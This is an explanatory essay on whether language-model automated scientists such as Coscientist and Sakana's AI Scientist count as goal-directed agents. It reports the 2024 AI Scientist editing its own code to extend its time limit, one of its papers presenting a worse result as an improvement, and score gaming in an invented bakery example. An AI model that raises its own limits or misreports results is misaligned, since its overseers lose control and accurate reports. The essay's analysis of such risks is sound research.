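# Language-model automated scientists as evidence on whether choosing experiments makes a system an agent

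## The question and the terms it needs

An automated scientist is a computer system that uses a language model to propose experiments and revise them in light of the results. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Research groups have built automated scientists since 2023, in chemistry, machine learning, mathematics and other fields, and some have worked against limits their builders set. Machines that chose their own experiments existed earlier. One was the robot scientist Adam, which studied baker's yeast and identified genes that encode enzymes biologists already knew were in the cell. In *Automating the practice of science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) call Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge.

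A system that only predicts seems to have no goals. A weather model that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, for example, does nothing to bring the rain about. A system that chooses experiments acts on the world, observes the result and uses what it learns to choose its next action, which is much of what people mean by an agent. Yet it may consist of little more than a predictor, a rule for choosing the next experiment and some code to connect them, and it is not obvious at what point combining these parts would produce a goal.

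In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI system that predicts and explains without having goals. They warn that a user could turn it into an agent by feeding its outputs and each new observation back into the next query. They also recommend it for research, in a cycle where the system suggests informative experiments, people carry them out or simulate them, and the results are added to its data. Both arrangements send results back to the system, so if only one of them makes an agent, something other than the feedback must explain the difference.

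### One turn of a closed loop

In a closed loop, a system uses the result of one experiment to help choose the next, without a person making the choice. The opposite is a programme of experiments that someone fixes before the first run. *ChemOS* (2020), a paper on software for self-driving laboratories, gives combinatorial chemistry as an example of a fixed programme.

In an invented example, a bakery sets up a loop to find the proving-chamber temperature that makes its dough rise well in an hour. A language model proposes testing 25, 35 and 45 °C. It also proposes two theories, one that the yeast becomes less active above 40 °C and the other that it tolerates the heat. A predictor, a component that only estimates what is likely to be true or to happen, works out the expected rise for each theory at each setting. Both theories imply a rise of 3 cm at 25 °C and 6 cm at 35 °C. At 45 °C, the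 expected rise is 2 cm if the yeast becomes less active and 8 cm if it tolerates the heat. With no evidence yet, the predictor gives each theory a probability of one half.

Next the selector, the component or rule that picks an experiment from the options, picks 45 °C. The language model writes the experiment code, a short program that heats the chamber and photographs the dough. The harness, the fixed program around the model, runs this code for at most an hour and records a rise of 2 cm. In the revision that follows, the predictor moves nearly all its probability to the theory that heat harms the yeast, and the model proposes smaller temperature steps around 35 °C. If the dough had risen 8 cm, the next round would have tested higher temperatures.

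The bakery's selector chose 45 °C because it maximises information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is right. Two equally likely theories leave one bit of uncertainty, and only the run at 45 °C can remove it. A selector that maximised expected rise would have picked 35 °C, where the expected rise is 6 cm, over 45 °C, where it is 5 cm, the average of 2 and 8. The 6 cm rise would not have helped decide between the theories, because both predicted it. Bengio and colleagues build their research cycle on information gain. *ChemOS* also describes maximising knowledge, but as a means to goals such as a higher yield or a shorter experiment. A loop's score is the number or verdict used to decide which results or programs to keep. If the bakery's loop kept whichever recipe rose highest, its score would be the height in centimetres.

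These components need not be separate pieces of software. One language model may propose, predict and select in a single stretch of generated text, in which case the code does not separate the prediction from the selection.

Loops also differ in how much they leave to people. Volk and Abolhasani (2024) grade laboratories on this in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*. In a "piecewise" system, an algorithm picks the conditions and a researcher carries data and instructions between the algorithm and the equipment. A "semi-closed-loop" system needs a person for some steps, such as a measurement, and a "closed-loop" system needs nobody. The highest grade is a "self-motivated" laboratory, which would define its own scientific objectives, and in 2024 they knew of none. The scale is useful because it separates carrying out experiments from setting their objective. Even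 a piecewise system uses results to choose the next experiment, and a laboratory that runs for days without human help may still pursue an objective that a person set.

### How developers train a language model

If a loop built on a language model pursues a goal, the goal came from somewhere, and the model's training is one candidate.

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the objective as maximising the sum, over the whole text, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds −0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring these figures closer to zero. The next token is already in the file whatever the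 model predicts, so training at this stage does not reward a prediction for its effect on the world.

This produces a model that continues text but does not yet do what a user asks. Instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good answers, helps it do so. Reinforcement learning usually follows: the model produces an answer, a scorer assigns a reward, and training strengthens behaviour that earned a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes the two common scorers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a second neural network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. With "verifiable rewards", it is a rule that compares the answer with a reference. At first, people had to supply all the good answers and ratings, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that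 the use of far cheaper synthetic data has since spread. With either scorer, training now makes outputs more or less likely according to their effects, even if the only effect is a pass from a checking program.

Bengio and colleagues write that a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it so. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) claims only that reinforcement learning "arguably" makes a model's behaviour more coherently goal-directed.

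The dividing line is less clean than that suggests. People have goals, and a model that imitates their writing can produce the words of someone pursuing an end that the prompt never mentioned. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces unintended goals first to imitation and treats reinforcement learning as an amplifier. There is some evidence that text alone shapes a model's behavior. Anthropic researchers reported in 2026 that training the company's Claude models on documents resembling ordinary pre-training text, including stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved their behavior, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Some of the documents concerned *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out the values the company intends for Claude. So a developer may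 deliberately give a model a goal through training text as well as through reward.

A goal can also lie outside the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an untuned model will serve a goal if the surrounding code puts that goal in the prompt at every step and carries out what the model writes. The model writes what a person with that goal would presumably have written next.

### Two accounts of agency

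"Agent" has no settled meaning in AI, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers require much less of an agent than people who study human behaviour do. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) discusses a definition by Floridi and Sanders, which requires that a system interact with its environment, run without direct outside control and adapt from experience. The definition does not mention goals, and nearly every closed-loop system would meet it, so it cannot help decide whether choosing experiments makes a system an agent. The terms used by the systems' builders do not help either. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), on automated discovery in cosmology, defines an agent as a language model plus its context and tools. It specifies the goal separately, for the system as a whole, and then describes discovery as a search for the policy, or rule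 for choosing actions, with the highest expected utility. This mathematics describes a goal-seeker, but using it does not establish that the system behaves like one.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. Goal-directedness is a preference, which the system acts on, for one outcome over another that is otherwise equal. A chess program, for example, favours winning over losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its makers give one class double weight. They argue that a goal-directed system needs some lasting state to keep track of its preference, because the choice of what to favour is arbitrary. They hold that the loss-of-control dangers they describe require all three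 parts, so removing any one would remove most of the risk.

The bakery's loop has few affordances and modest intelligence. If its selector maximises rise, the loop is goal-directed about dough. The account is harder to apply when the selector maximises information, because it then chooses experiments that settle something over those that settle nothing, however high the dough rises. That may or may not count as a goal, but Bengio and colleagues see a hazard either way, and they want safeguards to stop a system that designs experiments to reduce uncertainty from tampering with its sources of information.

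*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent, because the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider.

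Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change goes left. A further experiment separates ends from means. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position mattered to it only as a way to get the cheese. Some of the same researchers later took a similar approach to intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) ties intention to an agent's reasons for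 making a decision.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat goes on switching it as before, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning: the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy no longer changes. A language model whose parameters stay fixed during a run seems to be in the same position as that policy. But MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that such a model can still learn some things from its prompt, and a harness that writes each result into the next prompt gives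 it results to learn from. The model alone and the whole loop may well get different verdicts.

### Five questions for every case

Neither account works well as a yes-or-no label for automated scientists. Between them, though, they suggest five things to find out about each one.

1. Who set the goal? A preference has an origin, which may be the user's prompt, the builders' code or the model's training. A system that pursues an aim from the first line of its prompt is doing what its users asked, and an aim that nobody wrote down needs a different explanation.

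2. What does the selector maximise? The bakery's two possible selectors chose different experiments from identical predictions. Sometimes the answer is a formula. Where a language model chooses by writing a sentence there may be no formula to read, and an observer has to infer the aim from a run of choices.

3. Do results change the next choice? A programme that someone fixed in advance fails here at once. Among loops that pass, some only nudge a setting while others abandon a hypothesis, and a loop can also record results that its selector then ignores.

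4. What can the system alter beyond the experiment? Most automated methods of experimental design, Musslick and colleagues note, search a space of options that people defined beforehand. In the laboratory of *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* (2025), defining that space is the only job left to people. A model that writes its own experiment code has looser bounds. The bakery's code controls the camera as well as the heater, and a camera closer to the dough makes for taller dough. That would be gaming the score, which means obtaining a high score in a way that defeats its purpose; researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

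5. When blocked, does it find another route to the same end? A block changes what an action achieves, so it comes close to the experiment that Kenton and colleagues have in mind. Suppose the one-hour limit keeps cutting off a slow dough. The loop might report a failure, switch to a faster yeast or find a way to make the hour longer, much as the AI Scientist of 2024 edited its experiment code to extend its own time limit. A single detour could still be luck, like the rock in the pipe. Several different detours to one end would be much harder to put down to chance.

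## Coscientist and the choice of reaction conditions

Coscientist is a chemistry system that a group at Carnegie Mellon University built around GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) report six tests of it, two of which are relevant here. In one, Coscientist planned a pair of well-known reactions and ran them on a robot. In the other, GPT-4 played a game in which it picked reaction conditions, saw the yield and picked again. The outcome of one reaction helped decide the next only in the game.

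### Four commands and a robot

Coscientist's central part, the Planner, is a GPT-4 chat session. Its instructions list four commands. GOOGLE searches the web, PYTHON runs a calculation, DOCUMENTATION looks up how to operate a piece of equipment, and EXPERIMENT sends code to the laboratory hardware or prints a procedure for a person to follow. A user types a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions" and the Planner writes a command. Other software carries out the command and adds the output to the chat as a user message, and the Planner then writes its next command.

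Some commands call other language models. The web searcher, for example, is a model that writes search queries, reads the pages and returns an answer. The PYTHON command uses no model and runs the code in a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), an earlier account of the same system, describes the container as protection against unexpected actions by the Planner.

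The main hardware was an Opentrons OT-2, a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between the wells of a plastic plate. The researchers began by asking Coscientist to do things like colour every other row. They then gave it a command for measuring how much light each well absorbed and a plate with red, yellow and blue liquids in unknown positions. It wrote code that found the colours, but only after being prompted to think about how different colours absorb light.

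ChemCrow, another chemistry system from 2023, connected a language model to 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

### The cross-coupling reactions

For the hardest laboratory test, the researchers asked Coscientist to run a Suzuki reaction and a Sonogashira reaction. Both use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-based molecules. One is an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule carrying an atom such as bromine or iodine. The other is a boronic acid in the Suzuki reaction and an alkyne in the Sonogashira. The team stocked a plate with one boronic acid, one alkyne, several aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. Coscientist had to choose among them, calculate the volumes and write the robot's program.

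According to Stoughton's article for the US National Science Foundation, *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, Coscientist looked up the reactions, taking about half its pages from Wikipedia, and had a procedure in less than four minutes. It never put the boronic acid into the Sonogashira reaction, which would have been a basic mistake. Its choice of aryl halide and its reasons for the choice varied from run to run. Boiko and colleagues mention that it justified one choice by high reactivity and another, bromobenzene, by lower toxicity.

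The robot program used a wrong name for a function of the heater-shaker, the device that warms and mixes the plate. The team had required this device because it came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had to rely on the manual. Coscientist searched the documentation, corrected the name and ran the program successfully, without prompting from the researchers. Chemical analysis then found the expected product of each reaction.

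People still moved the plates by hand, although Boiko and colleagues write that no human decision-making was involved. People had also decided which chemicals to put on the plate, and Boiko analysed the samples afterwards.

Coscientist also did not run a second round of chemistry. It changed its next step in response to feedback about its code, but did not use the outcome of the two reactions to plan a third. The review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes Coscientist, which used feedback to interpret measurements or repair code, from systems that use measured yields to choose the next conditions. Laboratories now run this kind of feedback loop unattended. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed and measured dyes for 48 rounds per campaign, and either a language model or a statistical optimiser chose each mixture.

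### A game with a table of yields

To find out whether GPT-4 could use earlier data to guide later choices, the researchers replaced the laboratory with a table of known results. Other chemists had already run every combination of conditions in the table and recorded the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the most the reaction could give. GPT-4 "ran" an experiment by naming a combination, and the harness looked up the result.

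One of the two tables covered Suzuki reactions with different ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and tune its behaviour), bases and solvents. The other covered Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which join carbon to nitrogen, with different ligands, bases and additives. A game lasted at most 20 rounds, enough to try 5.2 per cent of the Suzuki combinations or 6.9 per cent of the Buchwald–Hartwig ones, so the tables held about 385 and 290 combinations.

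The full datasets are much larger because they cover the same reaction conditions for many starting materials. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) count 4,608 yields in the Buchwald–Hartwig set, from 3 bases, 4 ligands, 24 additives and 16 aryl halides. The bases, ligands and additives alone make 288 combinations, so each game presumably used one aryl halide.

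In every round, GPT-4 had to comment on the previous result, choose a combination and give a sensible chemical reason for it. The only hard rule was to write the choice in JSON, a standard data format. If the harness could not read the answer, it notified the model.

Boiko and colleagues scored each choice by its "normalised advantage":

(yield − average yield) ÷ (highest yield − average yield)

Suppose the average yield across the available reaction conditions is 40 per cent and the highest is 90. A choice that yields 65 per cent scores 0.5, one that yields 40 scores 0, and one that yields 15 scores −0.5. Random choices score zero on average. The researchers also tracked the best score so far, the "normalised maximum advantage", which can only rise or stay level. In the first round the two scores are equal, and they reflect how well the model chose before it had seen any results.

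The best score so far climbs even when the choices are random. Twenty random picks have roughly a 64 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 5 per cent of the options (1 − 0.95²⁰). The scores of individual choices don't tend to climb when the choices are random, so a rise in them is better evidence that a player is learning.

GPT-4's separate scores did rise over the rounds. On the Suzuki table, the researchers also tested a version with the yields of ten random combinations in the prompt. Some of GPT-4's first guesses were poor without these yields, but none were with them. Both versions improved at about the same rate and reached the same best score by the end. On the Buchwald–Hartwig table, GPT-4's results differed little between prompts that gave the compounds' names and prompts that gave SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's structure in text.

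The comparison with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's earlier model, provides little evidence about chemistry because GPT-3.5 so often failed to write valid JSON that it produced very few data points.

Bayesian optimisation was a stronger baseline. It fits a statistical model to the yields so far and predicts the yield of every untried combination, with an uncertainty. A formula then weighs the two to pick the next experiment. On the Suzuki table, its scores for individual experiments stayed around zero for the whole game. This may not be a failure, because a method that tries uncertain combinations to learn about them will often get low yields along the way. Boiko and colleagues say the best score so far is a fairer comparison for this reason, and GPT-4 was ahead on that measure too.

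It is unclear how much this depended on the particular optimiser. MacKnight and Gomes, who had both worked on Coscientist, and their colleagues later compared 18 newer language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation, running each method 20 times on each dataset. They found that Bayesian optimisation did well on Suzuki yields, but the models from Anthropic and OpenAI clearly beat it on the Buchwald–Hartwig data. Their search was also harder than the 2023 one because it included the choice of starting materials. The 2023 result is better evidence that GPT-4 could choose reaction conditions well than of how the methods rank.

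### What GPT-4 could and could not do

A person set the goal of a high yield in the prompt. The selector was GPT-4 itself, so there is no formula to inspect, but the rising scores suggest that it chose conditions for yield more than for information. It behaved more like the bakery selector that picks 35 °C than the one that picks 45 °C.

GPT-4 could only choose reaction conditions. The yields had already been measured and stored in a table, so nothing it wrote could change them. It also had no instrument it could adjust to get a better view of the reaction. The only thing that could block a choice was a failure to write it in valid JSON.

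The game is an unusually clear case of how a loop can have a goal and still have almost no room to pursue it in ways its users would object to. If the loop as a whole favours high yields and adjusts its choices to get them, it is goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense. But the goal came from the prompt, and the loop could pursue it only by picking another row.

In the laboratory, GPT-4 had more freedom because it wrote its own programs, and it did find ways round obstacles. The heater-shaker is one example. Boiko and colleagues describe another, which arose while GPT-4 was planning a study of how the Suzuki reaction works. Its code called for SymPy, a mathematics package that the container lacked. GPT-4 rewrote the calculation in basic Python, got no output because it had not told the program to print anything, and added the missing instruction. It therefore got past two obstacles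 while pursuing the same goal, which is the behaviour the fifth question concerns. But the user had set that goal, and the builders wanted the Planner to rewrite faulty code. Such persistence is useful in an assistant, and it would look the same, step by step, in a system that was working round a limit.

### Results or chemical knowledge?

It is harder to tell whether GPT-4's later choices depended on its earlier results. A model trained on a lot of chemistry text could do well by choosing conditions that chemists usually recommend, regardless of the earlier yields.

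The rising scores count against the explanation that the model worked only from memory. If it had, it would presumably have tried its best ideas first, and its later choices would have been no better. The head start is more direct evidence, because the same model, given the same options, made a better first choice when the prompt included extra yields. That improvement may not have taken much reasoning, however. The model could have avoided a poor first guess by finding the best of the ten combinations and changing one ingredient.

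GPT-4 may also have seen the datasets in training. Boiko and colleagues could not rule this out, but they argue that its first guesses would then have been better. That is a reasonable argument against memorisation of the table, but it does not rule out general knowledge of which ligands and bases tend to work, especially for a reaction as familiar as the Suzuki reaction. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) preferred less-studied reactions for a similar test, because language models appeared to have good knowledge of the Suzuki reaction.

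Giving the model false results is one way to separate the two explanations. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) did this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, where a model looked for genes that strongly affect a cell when switched off. It picked 128 genes in each of five rounds. In one version it saw the true measurements, and in the other it saw measurements shuffled among the genes. On one dataset Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 of these genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On another it found 51.8 with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Two smaller models also did about as well with false results as with true ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the choices came from prior knowledge and that feedback hardly mattered. Boiko and colleagues report no such control for GPT-4, so prior knowledge may account for much of the rise in their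 curves.

Akke and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed chemical knowledge from the task. They tested five recent models on seven datasets, with three versions of each prompt. One gave the real chemical names, one replaced most of them with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the chemical properties, and one disguised the whole problem, with options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". On average, chemical knowledge gave a benefit equal to about one batch of experiments, but the margin of error included no benefit. In every version, the models adjusted too much in response to new data, whereas a model relying on memory would have adjusted too little.

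They also offer another interpretation of the shuffling result. The models tended to choose combinations close to those already in the prompt, and shuffling the measurements doesn't change which combinations appear there. A model could therefore be sensitive to its history and still score about the same when the measurements are wrong.

These studies used other models and mostly other tasks, so they don't show what GPT-4 did in 2023. They do make it plausible that GPT-4 used chemical knowledge to find reasonable candidates and the yields to choose among them. The published curves don't show how much each contributed. A better test would keep the real names but rearrange the yields so that the ligand a chemist would recommend gave the worst results. GPT-4 would then show the sensitivity to consequences that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent only if it stopped choosing that ligand after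 a few bad rounds.

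## How the AI Scientist proposes, runs and revises experiments

In Coscientist's game, GPT-4 could only pick a row from a table, whereas the AI Scientist proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and writes a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. Sakana has since redesigned the system twice, each time changing how it chooses the next experiment.

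### From template to paper

Each run of the 2024 version starts from a template that people wrote, which contains code to train a small model, code to plot the results and a blank conference paper. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare and other text. Another trains diffusion models on two-dimensional shapes, such as a dinosaur. These models learn to turn random noise into samples that resemble their training data. A third template is for studying grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples.

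A language model then proposes ideas. People give it one or two examples, such as changing the learning rate, and it writes about 50 more, reading the earlier ideas before each new one. It writes a plan for each idea and scores the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It also searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.

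For each remaining idea, Aider, a coding assistant built around a language model, plans a list of experiments and edits the template's experiment code to run the first. If the code crashes or exceeds the time limit, the harness sends Aider the error, and Aider can try again up to four times. If the code finishes, Aider reads the results, writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal, revises its plan and edits the code for the next experiment. This repeats for up to five rounds. The harness reports a time-out as an error to fix, just as it would a typing mistake, and in some runs Aider responded by editing the time limit.

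After the last round, Aider plots the results and writes the paper section by section. Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper. Many ideas don't reach the writing stage. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 83 of the 146 ideas that passed the novelty check also completed their experiments, compared with 69 of 136 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

An automated reviewer grades the finished papers. GPT-4o reads the text without the figures, writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, in 2022. It accepted 61 per cent of the papers the conference had accepted and rejected 69 per cent of those it had rejected, for an average of 65 per cent. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same papers, the human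 figures were 48 and 83 per cent, for an average of 66 per cent. The automated reviewer was about as accurate overall but more lenient. It still gave scores of only 3 to 5 out of 10 to the ten papers that Lu and colleagues highlighted, whereas accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6.

### What the results changed

In the published design, the system adds the review of each finished paper to the archive, so the model can see how earlier ideas fared before it proposes another. In their actual experiments, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for reviews, which let them run many at once, and they saw no drop in the average review score. The outcome of one idea therefore could not influence the next. Results could guide later experiments only within the five rounds that Aider spent on a single idea.

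In at least one run, on diffusion models, the system revised its design after poor early results. It had proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail, with a small extra network to set the balance between them. Aider then reworked the extra network, and the final mismatch between the generated dinosaur and the real one was 12.8 per cent lower than with the template's original network. This impressed Lu and colleagues, although they suspect that the design worked for a different reason from the one given in the system's paper.

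Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system independently. They wrote a template for a simple film-recommendation program and asked the AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, for ways to make such programs use less energy. It worked on twelve ideas, ten of its own and two from the researchers. The novelty check passed all twelve, even though one of them, micro-batching, is a well-known technique. Five of the experiments never ran because Aider could not fix its own coding errors and often cycled through faulty versions of the same code.

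For the seven ideas that ran, Beel and colleagues counted how many characters the experiment code gained or lost in each round. The template started with 6,260 characters.

| Idea | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-fold cross-validation | +818 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive learning rate | +95 | +766 | +407 | +28 | +1 |
| Dynamic factor adjustment | +538 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
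| Green metrics | +168 | +97 | +162 | +176 | −18 |
| Quantised gradient descent | +1,173 | −36 | +17 | +258 | +169 |
| Time-aware early stopping | +392 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse-aware gradient descent | +524 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code grew by an average of 8 per cent in the first round and by much less afterwards. Nearly all of the later change in length came from three of the seven ideas.

A character count can miss a real change, since replacing a 2 with a 3 leaves the length the same, but in the e-fold experiment Aider failed to make that kind of change. Cross-validation checks a model's accuracy by splitting the data into parts and holding back each part in turn as a test. The standard method, k-fold, fixes the number of parts in advance, while e-fold adjusts it to save computing. The experiment was meant to use 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but Aider left the number at 2 throughout. It also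 never re-ran k-fold for comparison, and e-fold appeared more accurate, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. Repeated results from the same setting should have been a reason to recheck the code, but Aider apparently didn't.

Beel and colleagues used only one template and one model, GPT-4o, which Lu and colleagues had already found produced worse papers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Beel and colleagues' setup was probably not unusually hard. Seven of their twelve ideas (58 per cent) ran, compared with 51 and 57 per cent for the two models in the original tests.

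Aider could use results to revise an experiment but often did not, and in several of these runs the results seem to have made little difference to what it did next. It had to respond to errors, because the harness would not start the next experiment until the code ran. The harness did not require a response to disappointing results, so Aider could continue with the plan it had made before the first run.

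The selector in this version is the language model inside Aider. No formula ranks the options, and each edit builds on the code from the previous experiment, even if an earlier one gave a better result. Beel and colleagues found that the marks for interest and feasibility had no effect on which ideas were chosen, and that only the yes-or-no verdict on novelty did. Marks that a model gives before an experiment may not be much of a guide anyway. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites human studies in which language models' ideas seemed more novel than experts' ideas, but lost that advantage once people carried them out.

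It is hard to say what this selector maximises. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) quotes the prompt for generating ideas, which asks the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish". The system's writing shows traces of that ambition. The diffusion paper describes a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3 per cent improvement, although a lower number is better. But describing a bad result as a good one does not improve the result, so it is weak evidence of goal-directedness unless the same preference also affects which experiments the system runs.

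### Searching a tree of experiments

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) write in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the first version's experiments were often "short-sighted". Their version drops the templates. The model starts from a broad topic, writes something like a short grant proposal, checking the literature as it goes, and then writes the experiment code from scratch.

The system grows a tree of experiments rather than following a single line. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, program and results, and several nodes run at once. The harness marks a node as buggy if the program crashes or if a model that can read images finds problems in the plots. At every step, the harness picks some nodes to extend. With a set probability it picks a buggy node, which a language model then tries to repair. Otherwise, a language model chooses the most promising working node based on measured performance,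 the course of training and the quality of the plots. A model then writes an improved version of that experiment as a new branch.

Suppose AI Scientist-v2 tries three programs for classifying images. One crashes, one reaches an accuracy of 71 per cent and stops improving, and one is at 68 per cent and still improving when its run ends. The 2024 version would have continued from whichever came last. AIDE, an earlier tree-search program that inspired v2, chooses which program to build on by a single number such as accuracy, so it would favour the one at 71 per cent. The judging model in v2 also has information about how training went, so it might choose the one at 68 per cent.

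The search goes through four stages in a fixed order. The system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, carries out the main research plan and finally runs ablations, which remove or change one part at a time to find out which matter. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there. In their 2026 paper, Yamada and colleagues limit each node to one hour, compared with two hours per experiment in the version with templates.

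A language model selects experiments within fixed rules. It chooses roughly the most promising option, judged largely by measured performance. The harness schedules the experiments that are most useful for finding out why a method works, which are ablations and repeats with different random seeds. Similarly, the bakery's model might keep choosing 35 °C for the highest rise while a separate rule added the informative run at 45 °C.

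Results can directly influence the next choice, because the judging model reads them before it picks a node. Yamada and colleagues found that the papers improved when they allowed more nodes per search. But this is not good evidence that the model picks well, because the best result so far improves even with random choices, as in Coscientist's game.

The measure of improvement is also weak, because it came from an updated automated reviewer that accepts many poor papers. Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent for its underlying model to have seen in training. It accepted 83 per cent of the papers that the conference had accepted, but also 52 per cent of those that the conference had rejected. Its average accuracy of 66 per cent matches that of human reviewers at NeurIPS, who instead turned down about half of the good papers. The automated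 reviewer grades only finished papers, so its leniency does not affect which experiments the system runs.

### The workshop submissions

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025 to see how human reviewers would judge them. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about ideas that had failed to work. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45 per cent. It would very likely have been accepted, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had arranged with the organisers beforehand. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference.

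The successful paper tested whether penalising large changes in a network's internal representation from one step to the next would help it handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty did not help. When the researchers inspected the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets.

People made some of the most important choices in this test. The model produced about 40 ideas in two batches, with a change to the prompt in between, and the researchers picked three. They ran each idea several times and picked the best manuscript for each. Nobody intervened during a run. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would do so.

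The score of 6.33 is therefore evidence about the best of many runs, with people making selections at the start and the end. The outcome also did not depend on the system reaching high performance. The judging model favoured nodes that performed well, but the workshop was looking for methods that failed in interesting ways, so experiments that did poorly by the search's standard could still produce the paper that people preferred.

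### Keeping whatever scores higher

In October 2026, Sakana published a third system. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Scientist* that autonomous research agents are still prone to "myopic hill-climbing", which can leave them merely tuning settings. Hill-climbing means making a small change to the best version so far, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. A bakery loop that moved the temperature one degree at a time would settle near 35 °C and never reach the higher rise that another flour gives at 28 °C.

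That is a complaint about how far ahead the system looks. A hill-climber is still goal-directed, because it acts to raise its score.

The Agentic Scientist is designed to search more widely, but it still keeps only programs that improve the score. Every task comes with an evaluation program that gives each candidate a single score. Several workers search in parallel and share what they learn. In each cycle, one agent, which is not allowed to run experiments, reads the records of earlier attempts and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist that the attempt should satisfy. A second agent writes and tests the code. The new program replaces the worker's best one only if it runs correctly and scores strictly higher, whether or not it passes the checklist.

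The work of selecting experiments is split between a language model, which decides what to try, and a fixed rule, which decides what later attempts build on. The rule maximises the score, and people usually decide how to calculate it. A drafting agent can also write the evaluation program from a person's brief, although Lange and colleagues say it is unreliable on larger tasks. When it works, the person supplies the purpose and the system turns that purpose into the score it then tries to maximise.

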